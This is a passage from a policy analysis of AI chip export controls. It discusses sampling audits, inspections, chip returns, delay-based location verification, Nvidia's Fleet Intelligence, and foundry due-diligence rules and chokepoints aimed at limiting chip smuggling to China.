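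Large diversions therefore probably account for most of the diverted computing power, though nobody knows their exact share. If the aim is to limit China's total supply, the United States can do a good deal by monitoring the biggest buyers other than its own large cloud companies. The count at Megaspeed's sites revealed a gap of 50,000 chips without checks on every small customer. Because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case, such counts need evidence a buyer can't fake, such as responses from working chips. Officials also need to count the chips within weeks of delivery, since servers worth $510 million allegedly left in less than a month.

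Watching only large buyers is not enough if the aim is to stop any barred developer from assembling a strong cluster. Hsu got 87% as many chips into China as DeepSeek used for V3, through a company with a vacant office and almost no assets. Vetting before the sale should have caught a buyer like that. But a more careful smuggler could split the same number of chips among several plausible companies, and only checks on nearly every buyer would reliably find the missing chips.

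Officials could settle much of the dispute about how many chips are diverted by checking a random sample. Suppose that buyers outside the United States hold five million controlled chips and that 5% have gone missing. If officials chose 1,000 serial numbers at random and got reliable evidence of where each chip was, they would expect to find about 50 missing. They could then estimate the total at between roughly 180,000 and 320,000 chips with 95% confidence. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of smuggled chips is 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

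## Whether the location of an exported chip can be verified

A survey of 1,000 random serial numbers would work only if officials could find out where those chips were. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to do this, along with who would act, in what order, and how a dishonest owner might evade each check. They rate each method's effectiveness against state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who set up businesses to smuggle. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than on tests.

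### Papers, visits and cameras

The exporter's compliance staff, BIS or an outside auditor can trace the documents for a random sample of exported chips. They check that the licence, purchase order and invoice agree on the parties, quantity and destination, then compare them with the freight and warehouse records. If everything matches, they know that a crate with the right description reached the right address on a certain day.

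Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind complex company structures. They expect it to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. Accurate documents can also go out of date. Gigabyte sold a rack to a Malaysian customer with the required permits, and it later turned up in Shanghai.

An on-site inspection also starts with documents. The operator sends BIS or an auditor the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the data centre, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, confirm that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and take photographs that record the time and place. They report any discrepancies.

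Avellar and Grunewald give inspection a high rating, but its results depend on what inspectors do on site. They advise inspectors to test equipment and check people's credentials because of the Super Micro case, in which the accused allegedly displayed dummy servers and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. The inspectors may also be unreliable. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia requires in-person inspections for its high-end servers, but that they are often carried out by local Nvidia and Super Micro salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

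Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than sending an auditor there. In one version, the operator installs fixed cameras, each with a cryptographic certificate that lets the auditor confirm which device the pictures come from. Each camera is in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald give both versions a medium rating. They worry mainly that AI can generate a convincing live picture of a data centre that doesn't exist or no longer holds the chips. Unpredictable instructions make this harder, as do laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment independently of the cameras.

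### Asking for chips back

BIS could check chips without visiting the building. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips, by an established carrier, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. The deadline is short enough that a chip arriving on time was probably already in the country. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

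The burden on owners looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would already replace about 45 a year. BIS could lend a spare while it held the original. The diplomatic posts would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's label. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

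Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns highly, but researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less confident in them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise about the report he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals to the chip met all four criteria. The other three, including "mail-in inspections", fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

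The disagreement matters because returns are the least intrusive way for officials to examine a chip in person. Testing the chip electronically when it arrives would detect false labels and replicas, but it would not prove where the chip had been the day before. BIS would still depend on the deadline and the carrier's record of where it picked up the parcel.

### How many chips to check

Both inspections and returns depend on sampling, because nobody can examine millions of chips by hand. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a buyer's chips are missing and officials check *n* chips at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding the chip present, so the probability that all *n* are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

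P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% or 99% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the buyer owns, provided the buyer owns many more chips than are sampled. Officials need 22 checks to detect a 10% loss whether the buyer has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But they need a separate sample for each buyer, so applying the same test to 1,000 buyers would take 22,000 checks. Sampling is therefore more practical for monitoring a few large companies than many small ones.

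The first row of the table describes Megaspeed, the Singapore company where Nvidia's count left about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips unaccounted for, or about 37%. If all of those chips were missing, five random checks would have had about a 90% chance of revealing that chips were missing, and ten about a 99% chance. If half of them were only waiting in boxes, the missing share would be 18%, and officials would have needed 12 checks for a 90% chance.

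If officials checked 100 chips at Megaspeed, they could estimate how many were missing as well as confirm that some were. They would expect to find about 37 of them missing, and could put the total between roughly 37,000 and 63,000 with 95% confidence. That would be enough to justify an investigation, but probably not to prove in court how many chips had been smuggled.

These results depend on several assumptions:

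- Officials choose the chips, and the owner can't predict which ones they will choose.
- They draw the serial numbers from a reliable register of everything the buyer received. An inspector who picks 22 chips from the racks will find all 22 there, however many have gone.
- They sample chips across all the buyer's sites and servers. The eight chips in a standard server usually move together, so checking all eight provides little more information than checking one.
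- The check recognises a missing chip. If replicas fooled inspectors half the time, they would need 45 checks instead of 22 to detect a 10% loss with the same confidence.
- The owner can't bring a chip back before officials look for it.

### A register of serial numbers

The register is the hardest of these conditions to meet because BIS does not have one. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. BIS could combine those notices into a list of each chip's serial number and current owner. Avellar and Grunewald want such a register to include re-exports from third countries, but acknowledge that some re-exporters and foreign governments may not cooperate.

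Mistakes in the register limit how small a loss officials can detect. If the register gives the wrong owner for 1% of chips, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten that seem to be missing but aren't. A buyer that has diverted 1% of its chips would be hard to distinguish from one with poor paperwork, though a 37% gap would still be obvious.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without serial numbers, an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a company bought can notice that the building is too small to hold them. A register of serial numbers could also reveal two companies reporting the same number, or one reseller appearing repeatedly in the history of missing chips.

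A list of chips may also be more useful than a list of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips because the chip supply chain is narrow and hidden data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so looking for very large buildings may not be enough.

### Timing a signed reply

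Delay-based verification uses a chip's response time to a server as evidence of its location. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens this to Apple's Find My service for locating phones, but the result is much less precise. A verifier learns that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, not which building it is in.

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that is unique to each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The check has three steps:

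1. A reference server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key for that chip.

The signature shows which chip answered. The random number shows that the reply is new, since nobody could have recorded a signature on a number that did not yet exist. The delay limits how far away the chip can be.

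Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the signal can cover at most 200*t* km. Half of that is the outward journey, so the distance *d* between the chip and the server must satisfy:

*d* ≤ 100 × *t* km

A reply after 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip take time to handle the message. These delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

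The limit assumes that the whole path is fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so if an adversary could build a radio link, a cautious verifier would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

### A chip in Malaysia and a server in Singapore

Suppose a company buys an H100 for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the reference server is in Singapore. The nearest part of China's Hainan province is almost 2,000 km from the server, so a signal through fibre would take nearly 20 ms to get there and back. The table shows what different delays would establish about the chip's location.

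| Signed reply arrives after | Chip is within | What officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km of Singapore | It is in Singapore, southern Malaysia or a nearby part of Indonesia |
| 8 ms | 800 km | It is not in mainland China or Hainan, but it could be in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or southern Thailand |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Malaysia or southern China |

A 1 ms reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia. To establish that, officials would need the chip to reply to several servers. Each reply time would place the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip would be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. A server in Kuala Lumpur would help locate a chip in that city, but Johor's data centres are so close to the Singapore border that officials may never be able to tell from timing alone which side a chip is on. They would not need to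 if they only wanted to know whether the chip is in China.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because congestion or an indirect cable route can also delay the signal. The server should repeat the test and use the fastest valid reply. A single reply after 8 ms rules out Hainan, even if a hundred others took 30 ms. If a chip in Johor never replied in under 20 ms, officials would have reason to ask why.

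Hoefer objects that people can easily send location signals through proxy networks, intermediate computers that disguise where a message comes from. This is a good objection to methods that rely on internet addresses, but a weaker one to timed signatures. A computer in Johor could receive the random number and forward it to a chip in China, but only the chip could sign it, and the reply would still need the full travel time, so the proxy would make the chip look further away.

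Burga, a supporter of location verification who is quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the method keeps the owner's data private. The check doesn't reveal what the customer is computing, so it also can't identify a barred company that rents the chip remotely.

### Where timing fails

The most important gap is before installation, when a chip can't reply. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly left for China within weeks. A system that waited for the chips to come online at the buyer's site would have had no replies to measure. BIS could reduce this gap by setting a deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery. It would then know which chips were late, but possibly only after they had reached China.

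The government can also directly track shipments it already suspects. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of diversion to China. A hidden tracker covers the journey, which delay-based verification misses, but it is practical only for a small number of shipments identified in advance.

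The method also relies on the chip's key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognised the same chips again with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were too small to show how often it would confuse two chips among millions.

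Attackers could also take over a reference server and falsify the measured times. Avellar and Grunewald add that some owners might manipulate the network connection to change how far away a chip appears to be. They recommend a dense network of reference servers near high-risk places and a register that ties each chip to a declared site. A chip declared to be in Johor whose replies repeatedly fit another place should then stand out.

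Satellite positioning is more precise than timing but has weaknesses that timing avoids. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that satellite signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also says that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and that it is precise enough for export controls.

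An internet address can suggest where a chip is but cannot prove it. On 22 October 2026 the security company Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* says the chips' owners had left monitoring software open to the public. Lava warned that the chips could be in another country with their traffic routed through China, and that the finding did not prove a breach of export controls. The software disclosed each chip's unique identifier, so a register of chip owners could have shown whom to ask about them.

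Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which neighbouring computers regularly check that they can still reach one another. This could reveal that someone had removed one server from a group sold to Saudi Arabia, without disclosing where the others were. But if a smuggler moved the whole group, the computers could still reach one another. This is a serious weakness, because the largest known diversions allegedly involved whole shipments.

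### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated early on that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, allows for a larger network, with 100 to 500 new reference servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developing the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would add less than $1 million.

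The $12.5 million equals about 15 minutes of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in autumn 2026. If the network served five million chips, it would cost at most $2.50 per chip per year. These estimates leave out the cost of keeping a register and investigating chips that do not reply, which could be much larger.

CSET compared timed signals with physical inspection in September 2026. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Tavenner reports that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

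This result is to be expected because, once the reference servers are running, testing another chip costs almost nothing, whereas each inspection requires people to travel to a building. Suppose a visit costs $20,000, a figure invented for illustration. The largest network's annual cost of $12.5 million would then fund 625 visits. If each visit covered a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors would check 625,000 of the five million chips once, while the servers could test every connected chip every hour.

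Feldgoise says that timed signals have serious limitations and that inspections are still useful for following up the results. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets its four criteria, which would let companies choose between signals and inspections.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional tracking software that customers can use to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could prevent smuggling.

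Nvidia is now requiring some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The software is free and is meant to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of a customer's chips for BIS audits (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Without a penalty, a smuggler could choose not to install the software. Nvidia could refuse to sell to that customer again, but this would not recover the chips. Nvidia's site checks after delivery will need better inspectors than the salespeople who often did them before.

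It is also unclear whether the compulsory version relies on timed signatures. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays with its own servers, and that these will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. If Fleet Intelligence only passed on a location supplied by the customer's own network, its report would be closer to a company declaration than to direct evidence. BIS should therefore ask who runs the servers, who checks the signatures and whether the customer can alter the result.

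Nvidia also reportedly took a step that did not depend on tracking, telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Nvidia to disclose which businesses buy its chips so that Malaysia could help prevent unauthorised re-exports. If Nvidia agreed, Malaysian officials could check customers who did not reply to the company's software.

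### Whether tracking is feasible

When Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, its supporters said the necessary technology existed. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a comprehensive review of technical feasibility first. The association still had doubts when it opposed the Act in March 2026.

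Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said the company's representatives had reacted to the Act's technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing and said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Infobae.

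Foster's account of a private conversation would not be strong evidence by itself, because he sponsors the Act, but other evidence supports it. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence also supports Foster's account.

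The industry's doubts about the timetable and security are more reasonable. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, while IAPS estimated that a software-based system could be ready in six months, so the Act's deadlines are plausible only if existing hardware is good enough. A demonstration with cooperative owners does not show how well the method would resist a buyer who had spent millions of dollars on smuggled chips and was determined to hide them.

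The evidence therefore suggests that location can be verified for chips that are installed, connected to the internet and owned by people who want to show they have obeyed the rules. These owners hold most of the chips, so if their chips respond to location checks, officials can spend their time on the rest.

### Using a light check to direct closer ones

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the methods in layers, with timed signals as a continuous first check, occasional video to confirm the results, and site visits for high-risk exports or unexplained anomalies. This spares all but a few owners from a site visit.

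In the earlier example, ordinary faults stopped 0.1% of five million chips abroad from responding, which left 5,000 to investigate. But these faults should be spread widely among buyers. A company with 5,000 chips would normally have about five that don't respond, so it would stand out if it had 500.

The chips could still have stopped signaling for an innocent reason, such as a broken network connection at one site. Officials could first ask the operator to restore the connection. If the signals did not resume, they could arrange a video walkthrough the same day and ask to see those chips' serial numbers. They could then require the operator to return ten of those chips within 48 hours. This would be far more efficient than requesting ten chips at random, because officials would already know which chips had stopped signaling.

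If the chips did not arrive, inspectors could visit without warning. They would connect a reference server inside the building and have each chip sign a new random number, which a dummy server with a genuine label could not do. They should also test a random sample of chips that had been replying normally, because a smuggler with a stolen key could make a missing chip seem to be there.

Small buyers are harder to sort in this way. A single fault could cut off all eight chips in a company's only server, and officials could not tell this from a diversion by counting silent chips. They would need to know whether the same owners controlled other companies whose servers had also gone silent.

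## Whether control of a few producers could replace tracking

Location checks work worst on small buyers, of which there are thousands. But only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, and officials could supervise all of them. Supporters of looser monitoring argue that this supervision would achieve much of what tracking does.

The argument depends on chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that control of them affects everything downstream. Four questions help to identify one:

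- How many suppliers are there?
- How long would a customer who lost them need to find or build a replacement?
- How much of the final output depends on them?
- Will the governments with authority over them cooperate?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe what a government can do when it has power over the few companies that many people's transactions pass through. It can observe the transactions, and it can deny access by making the companies cut someone off. One of their examples is SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Denial can undermine observation over time, since a country that fears losing access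 has a reason to build its own network that the first government can't observe.

For AI chips, observation means counting the chips produced and checking who orders them. Denial means refusing Chinese companies the machines, memory or manufacturing they need to produce their own chips. Only observation could partly replace tracking, because denial affects chips that China makes or orders, not Nvidia chips that smugglers divert.

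### Five possible chokepoints

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Governments with the most authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
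| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 66% of the computing capacity the five largest designers have shipped | United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and it has not shipped any to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). This chokepoint has the fewest suppliers of the five. However, Chinese factories run more than 300 ASML machines, including an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can use DUV machines to make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, the oldest that most leading AI chips use, by printing a layer in several passes. The extra passes take time and cause defects.

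Those defects limit what SMIC, China's leading foundry, can produce. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. SMIC would have had to process at least 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2024. Together, they had the raw computing speed of about 76,000 H100s, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China that year.

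SMIC has had more than a year to improve since then, but China's output still seems far behind. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

High-bandwidth memory shows how advance warning can weaken a chokepoint. The United States restricted sales of advanced memory to China in December 2024, but news of the plan had leaked in August. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to replace the foreign suppliers and has stockpiled DUV machines.

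Packaging is a weaker chokepoint because more companies can do it. Huawei's supply chain could already package AI chips in early 2025, though the process ruined about a quarter of its Ascend 910C processors. Control over chip design is even less useful for denying China chips, since Huawei, Cambricon and Biren all have capable designers. In mid-2025, Huawei's best chip performed about a third as many operations per second as Nvidia's B200. But CUDA, the software on which most AI developers have built their programs, gives Nvidia a stronger hold on customers than this performance lead does.

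### Counting chips at the source

Foundries and packaging companies know how many chips they make. Officials could subtract every chip they can account for from that total and investigate the rest. The table shows an invented example for one chip model, with one die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit) in each package.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Working dies from the foundry | 1,000,000 |
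| Lost in packaging and testing | −40,000 |
| In warehouses or in transit | −110,000 |
| Counted in known data centres | −800,000 |
| Remainder | 50,000 |

Suppose the figure for packaging losses could be wrong by 10,000 chips, the stock by 20,000 and the data-centre count by 16,000. If all three errors shifted the remainder in the same direction, its true value could be anywhere from 4,000 to 96,000. A gap of 50,000, like the one at Megaspeed, would deserve an inquiry, but a missing cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with about 2,000 chips, would be too small to distinguish from these errors.

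Subtraction gives the number of missing chips but doesn't show who has them or where they are. The 50,000 could be in one Shanghai data centre, or 5,000 companies could each have ten. Many could also be in lawful use at universities and small firms whose servers nobody has counted. To identify suspects, officials would need a register of chip owners, which BIS lacks.

Epoch AI already makes a rough count from public information, using company reports to estimate sales and customs records to estimate which countries received the chips. But a 1% error in counting the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025 would be 200,000 chips, enough for nearly a hundred clusters like DeepSeek's. BIS could make a much more accurate count if it had factory records.

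### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

Foundries can also check who is ordering a chip, but that check failed at TSMC. American controls were supposed to cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced factories in 2020. But government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, and that Huawei now has all of them.

TSMC had officially made the chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company. Engineers who took the hardware apart found that the dies matched those in Huawei's processors, Blablová and Rahman report. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, told the authorities and said it had complied with all regulations. By July 2025, TSMC was under a US investigation that could have led to a fine of more than $1 billion.

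Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million would make a million processors, or 750,000 after packaging losses. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60% of an H100's performance when running AI models, though it was unattractive for training them. At that rate, the stockpile would equal about 450,000 H100s for running models, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This estimate assumes that the officials' figure is right and that Huawei has enough memory to finish every processor.

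Supervising a few producers is therefore cheap, but a mistake by one of them can do more damage. A foundry that fails to recognise a front company can supply a large part of a country's chip needs, whereas a distributor that makes the same mistake may lose a few hundred chips.

### The presumption that a chip is controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries had relied largely on what designers told them about a chip's performance. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), this was unreliable because a contract may forbid the foundry to study the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. BIS's existing warning sign applied to chips with high-bandwidth memory and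 more than 50 billion transistors, so a customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors and have another company build it into something more powerful.

The rule relies on facts that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it comes from the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one. As first written, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

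- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The manufacturer estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die has 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but a package containing two of these dies has 54 billion and exceeds it. A foundry that shipped the dies separately would see only the count for each die, so the rule requires an attestation from whoever does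 the packaging.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. No designer on the list is from mainland China. Authorised status is for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or a country on BIS's lists of close partners, and no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The foundry must vet authorised designers and report to BIS every quarter on what it sold them and in what quantities. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can keep the status only by applying for approval, and only for 180 days.

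BIS placed the reporting duty on foundries because a small number of them can help verify a much larger number of designers. This is what Farrell and Newman mean by observation. But the quarterly reports don't cover approved designers, so BIS receives production figures for a little-known German start-up but not for Nvidia. The reports can reveal a new front company, but they can't be used to count the chips that smugglers most want. BIS says it may require reporting for approved companies that raise security concerns, but it would need reports on all approved companies to do the subtraction.

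### The November 2026 tightening

Under the two attestation routes, Chinese designers could order a chip from an advanced TSMC process without an American licence if the chip stayed under the transistor limit and a trusted company packaged it. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026).

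On that day BIS closed both routes to designers from several groups of countries, including China and the five countries that now need licences for chip imports. The test applies to the designer's location and to its ultimate parent's headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by opening a design office in Germany. BIS also introduced a licence requirement for data-centre chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. This requirement applies whatever the destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

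Israel is an American ally with many chip designers, but it isn't on the lists that give designers authorised status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them. Without a licence, a foundry now can't ship an Israeli start-up's new AI processor anywhere, even to a customer in the United States. The start-up can apply for approval, but until BIS grants it, a start-up in Taiwan with the same design can get its chips shipped more easily.

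TSMC has gone further than checking transistor counts. People familiar with its instructions told Reuters that it is halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also wants closer scrutiny of customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including when orders are placed through subsidiaries in Europe, Japan or the United States. These checks might have exposed the shell companies behind the Huawei orders.

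The presumption also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old, and manufacturers use them for phones, televisions and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. Samsung and TSMC also paused some deliveries of phone chips to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). The Exame article adds that licences for consumer chips are likely to follow.

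BIS has therefore accepted more false alarms to miss fewer disguised AI chips. This is reasonable at a foundry, where one missed customer can account for 2 million dies, but only if BIS can process the resulting licence applications quickly.

### The Match Act and the allies

The Match Act would tighten control one stage earlier in the supply chain, over chipmaking equipment. A bipartisan group introduced it in April 2026, and it is due to go into the annual defence bill. As introduced, it would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their restrictions on this equipment with American ones. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls on their companies.

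Since December 2024, the American foreign direct product rule has covered certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contains even one American-origin chip, and BIS tells companies to presume that all equipment of these types contains one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The rule restricts shipments of the most sensitive machines to anywhere in China, but restricts most others only when they are going to listed factories.

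Restricting new sales may have little effect soon, because IO+ reports that CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But the machines need regular maintenance, and without ASML's engineers the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Restricting servicing would therefore have a stronger effect. The original bill would have banned servicing of restricted machines, but Eastland reports that negotiators changed it to require companies to get American permission instead.

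*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government considers the Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The government has restricted some DUV exports since 2023, but it prefers to decide on licences case by case and fears that the Act would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. China also provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief warned that a complete servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%.

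Critics of the Act also ask why a Dutch company should give up sales of older machines while Nvidia has been selling advanced chips to China. The question is hard to answer because BIS has approved nearly 900,000 such chips. The best reply is that a country that has to buy its chips is easier to cut off later than one that can make them, but the Dutch would still bear a cost that American chip designers have avoided.

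Washington could probably force ASML to comply because the company depends heavily on American technology. It would still need Dutch officials to share licence records and investigate evasion, and they would have less reason to help with controls their government had rejected. Lithography therefore has the fewest suppliers to control but the weakest prospects for cooperation.

### Which monitoring tasks remain

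Control of producers makes some monitoring unnecessary. If foundries vet every designer before production, officials don't have to search the world for advanced chips that Chinese companies have secretly ordered from TSMC or Samsung, and customs officers don't have to test finished chips to identify disguised AI processors. BIS could also use production records for every designer to check whether a register of chip owners was complete, and so avoid the mistake inspectors made in Iraq.

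Producers can do much less about chips after a sale. In the Super Micro case, the servers contained chips from Nvidia, an approved designer, so the foundry rule would have allowed them all. The same is true of the Blackwell chips in the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai. TSMC knew who had designed those chips and how many it had made, but it could not have known that the fourth or fifth owner would send them to China. Nvidia can stop supplying a whole region, as it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to do in Southeast Asia, but that also cuts off honest buyers. Counting production also does not identify who rents a chip in a lawful data centre.

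Tighter control of production may even increase smuggling. CSIS cites a report by The Information that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could lawfully sell its A800 and H800 in China, because those chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. Demand grew after BIS restricted them in October 2023. Chinese AI companies have now also lost the chips that TSMC and Samsung made for Chinese designers, and SMIC is unlikely to replace them quickly. Until it does, smuggled Nvidia chips will be worth more to those companies.

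## Whether the real user can be identified, including users who rent

A foundry has to vet only the companies that design chips, while the firms that sell finished servers have to vet anyone who might buy a server and now also anyone who might rent time on it.

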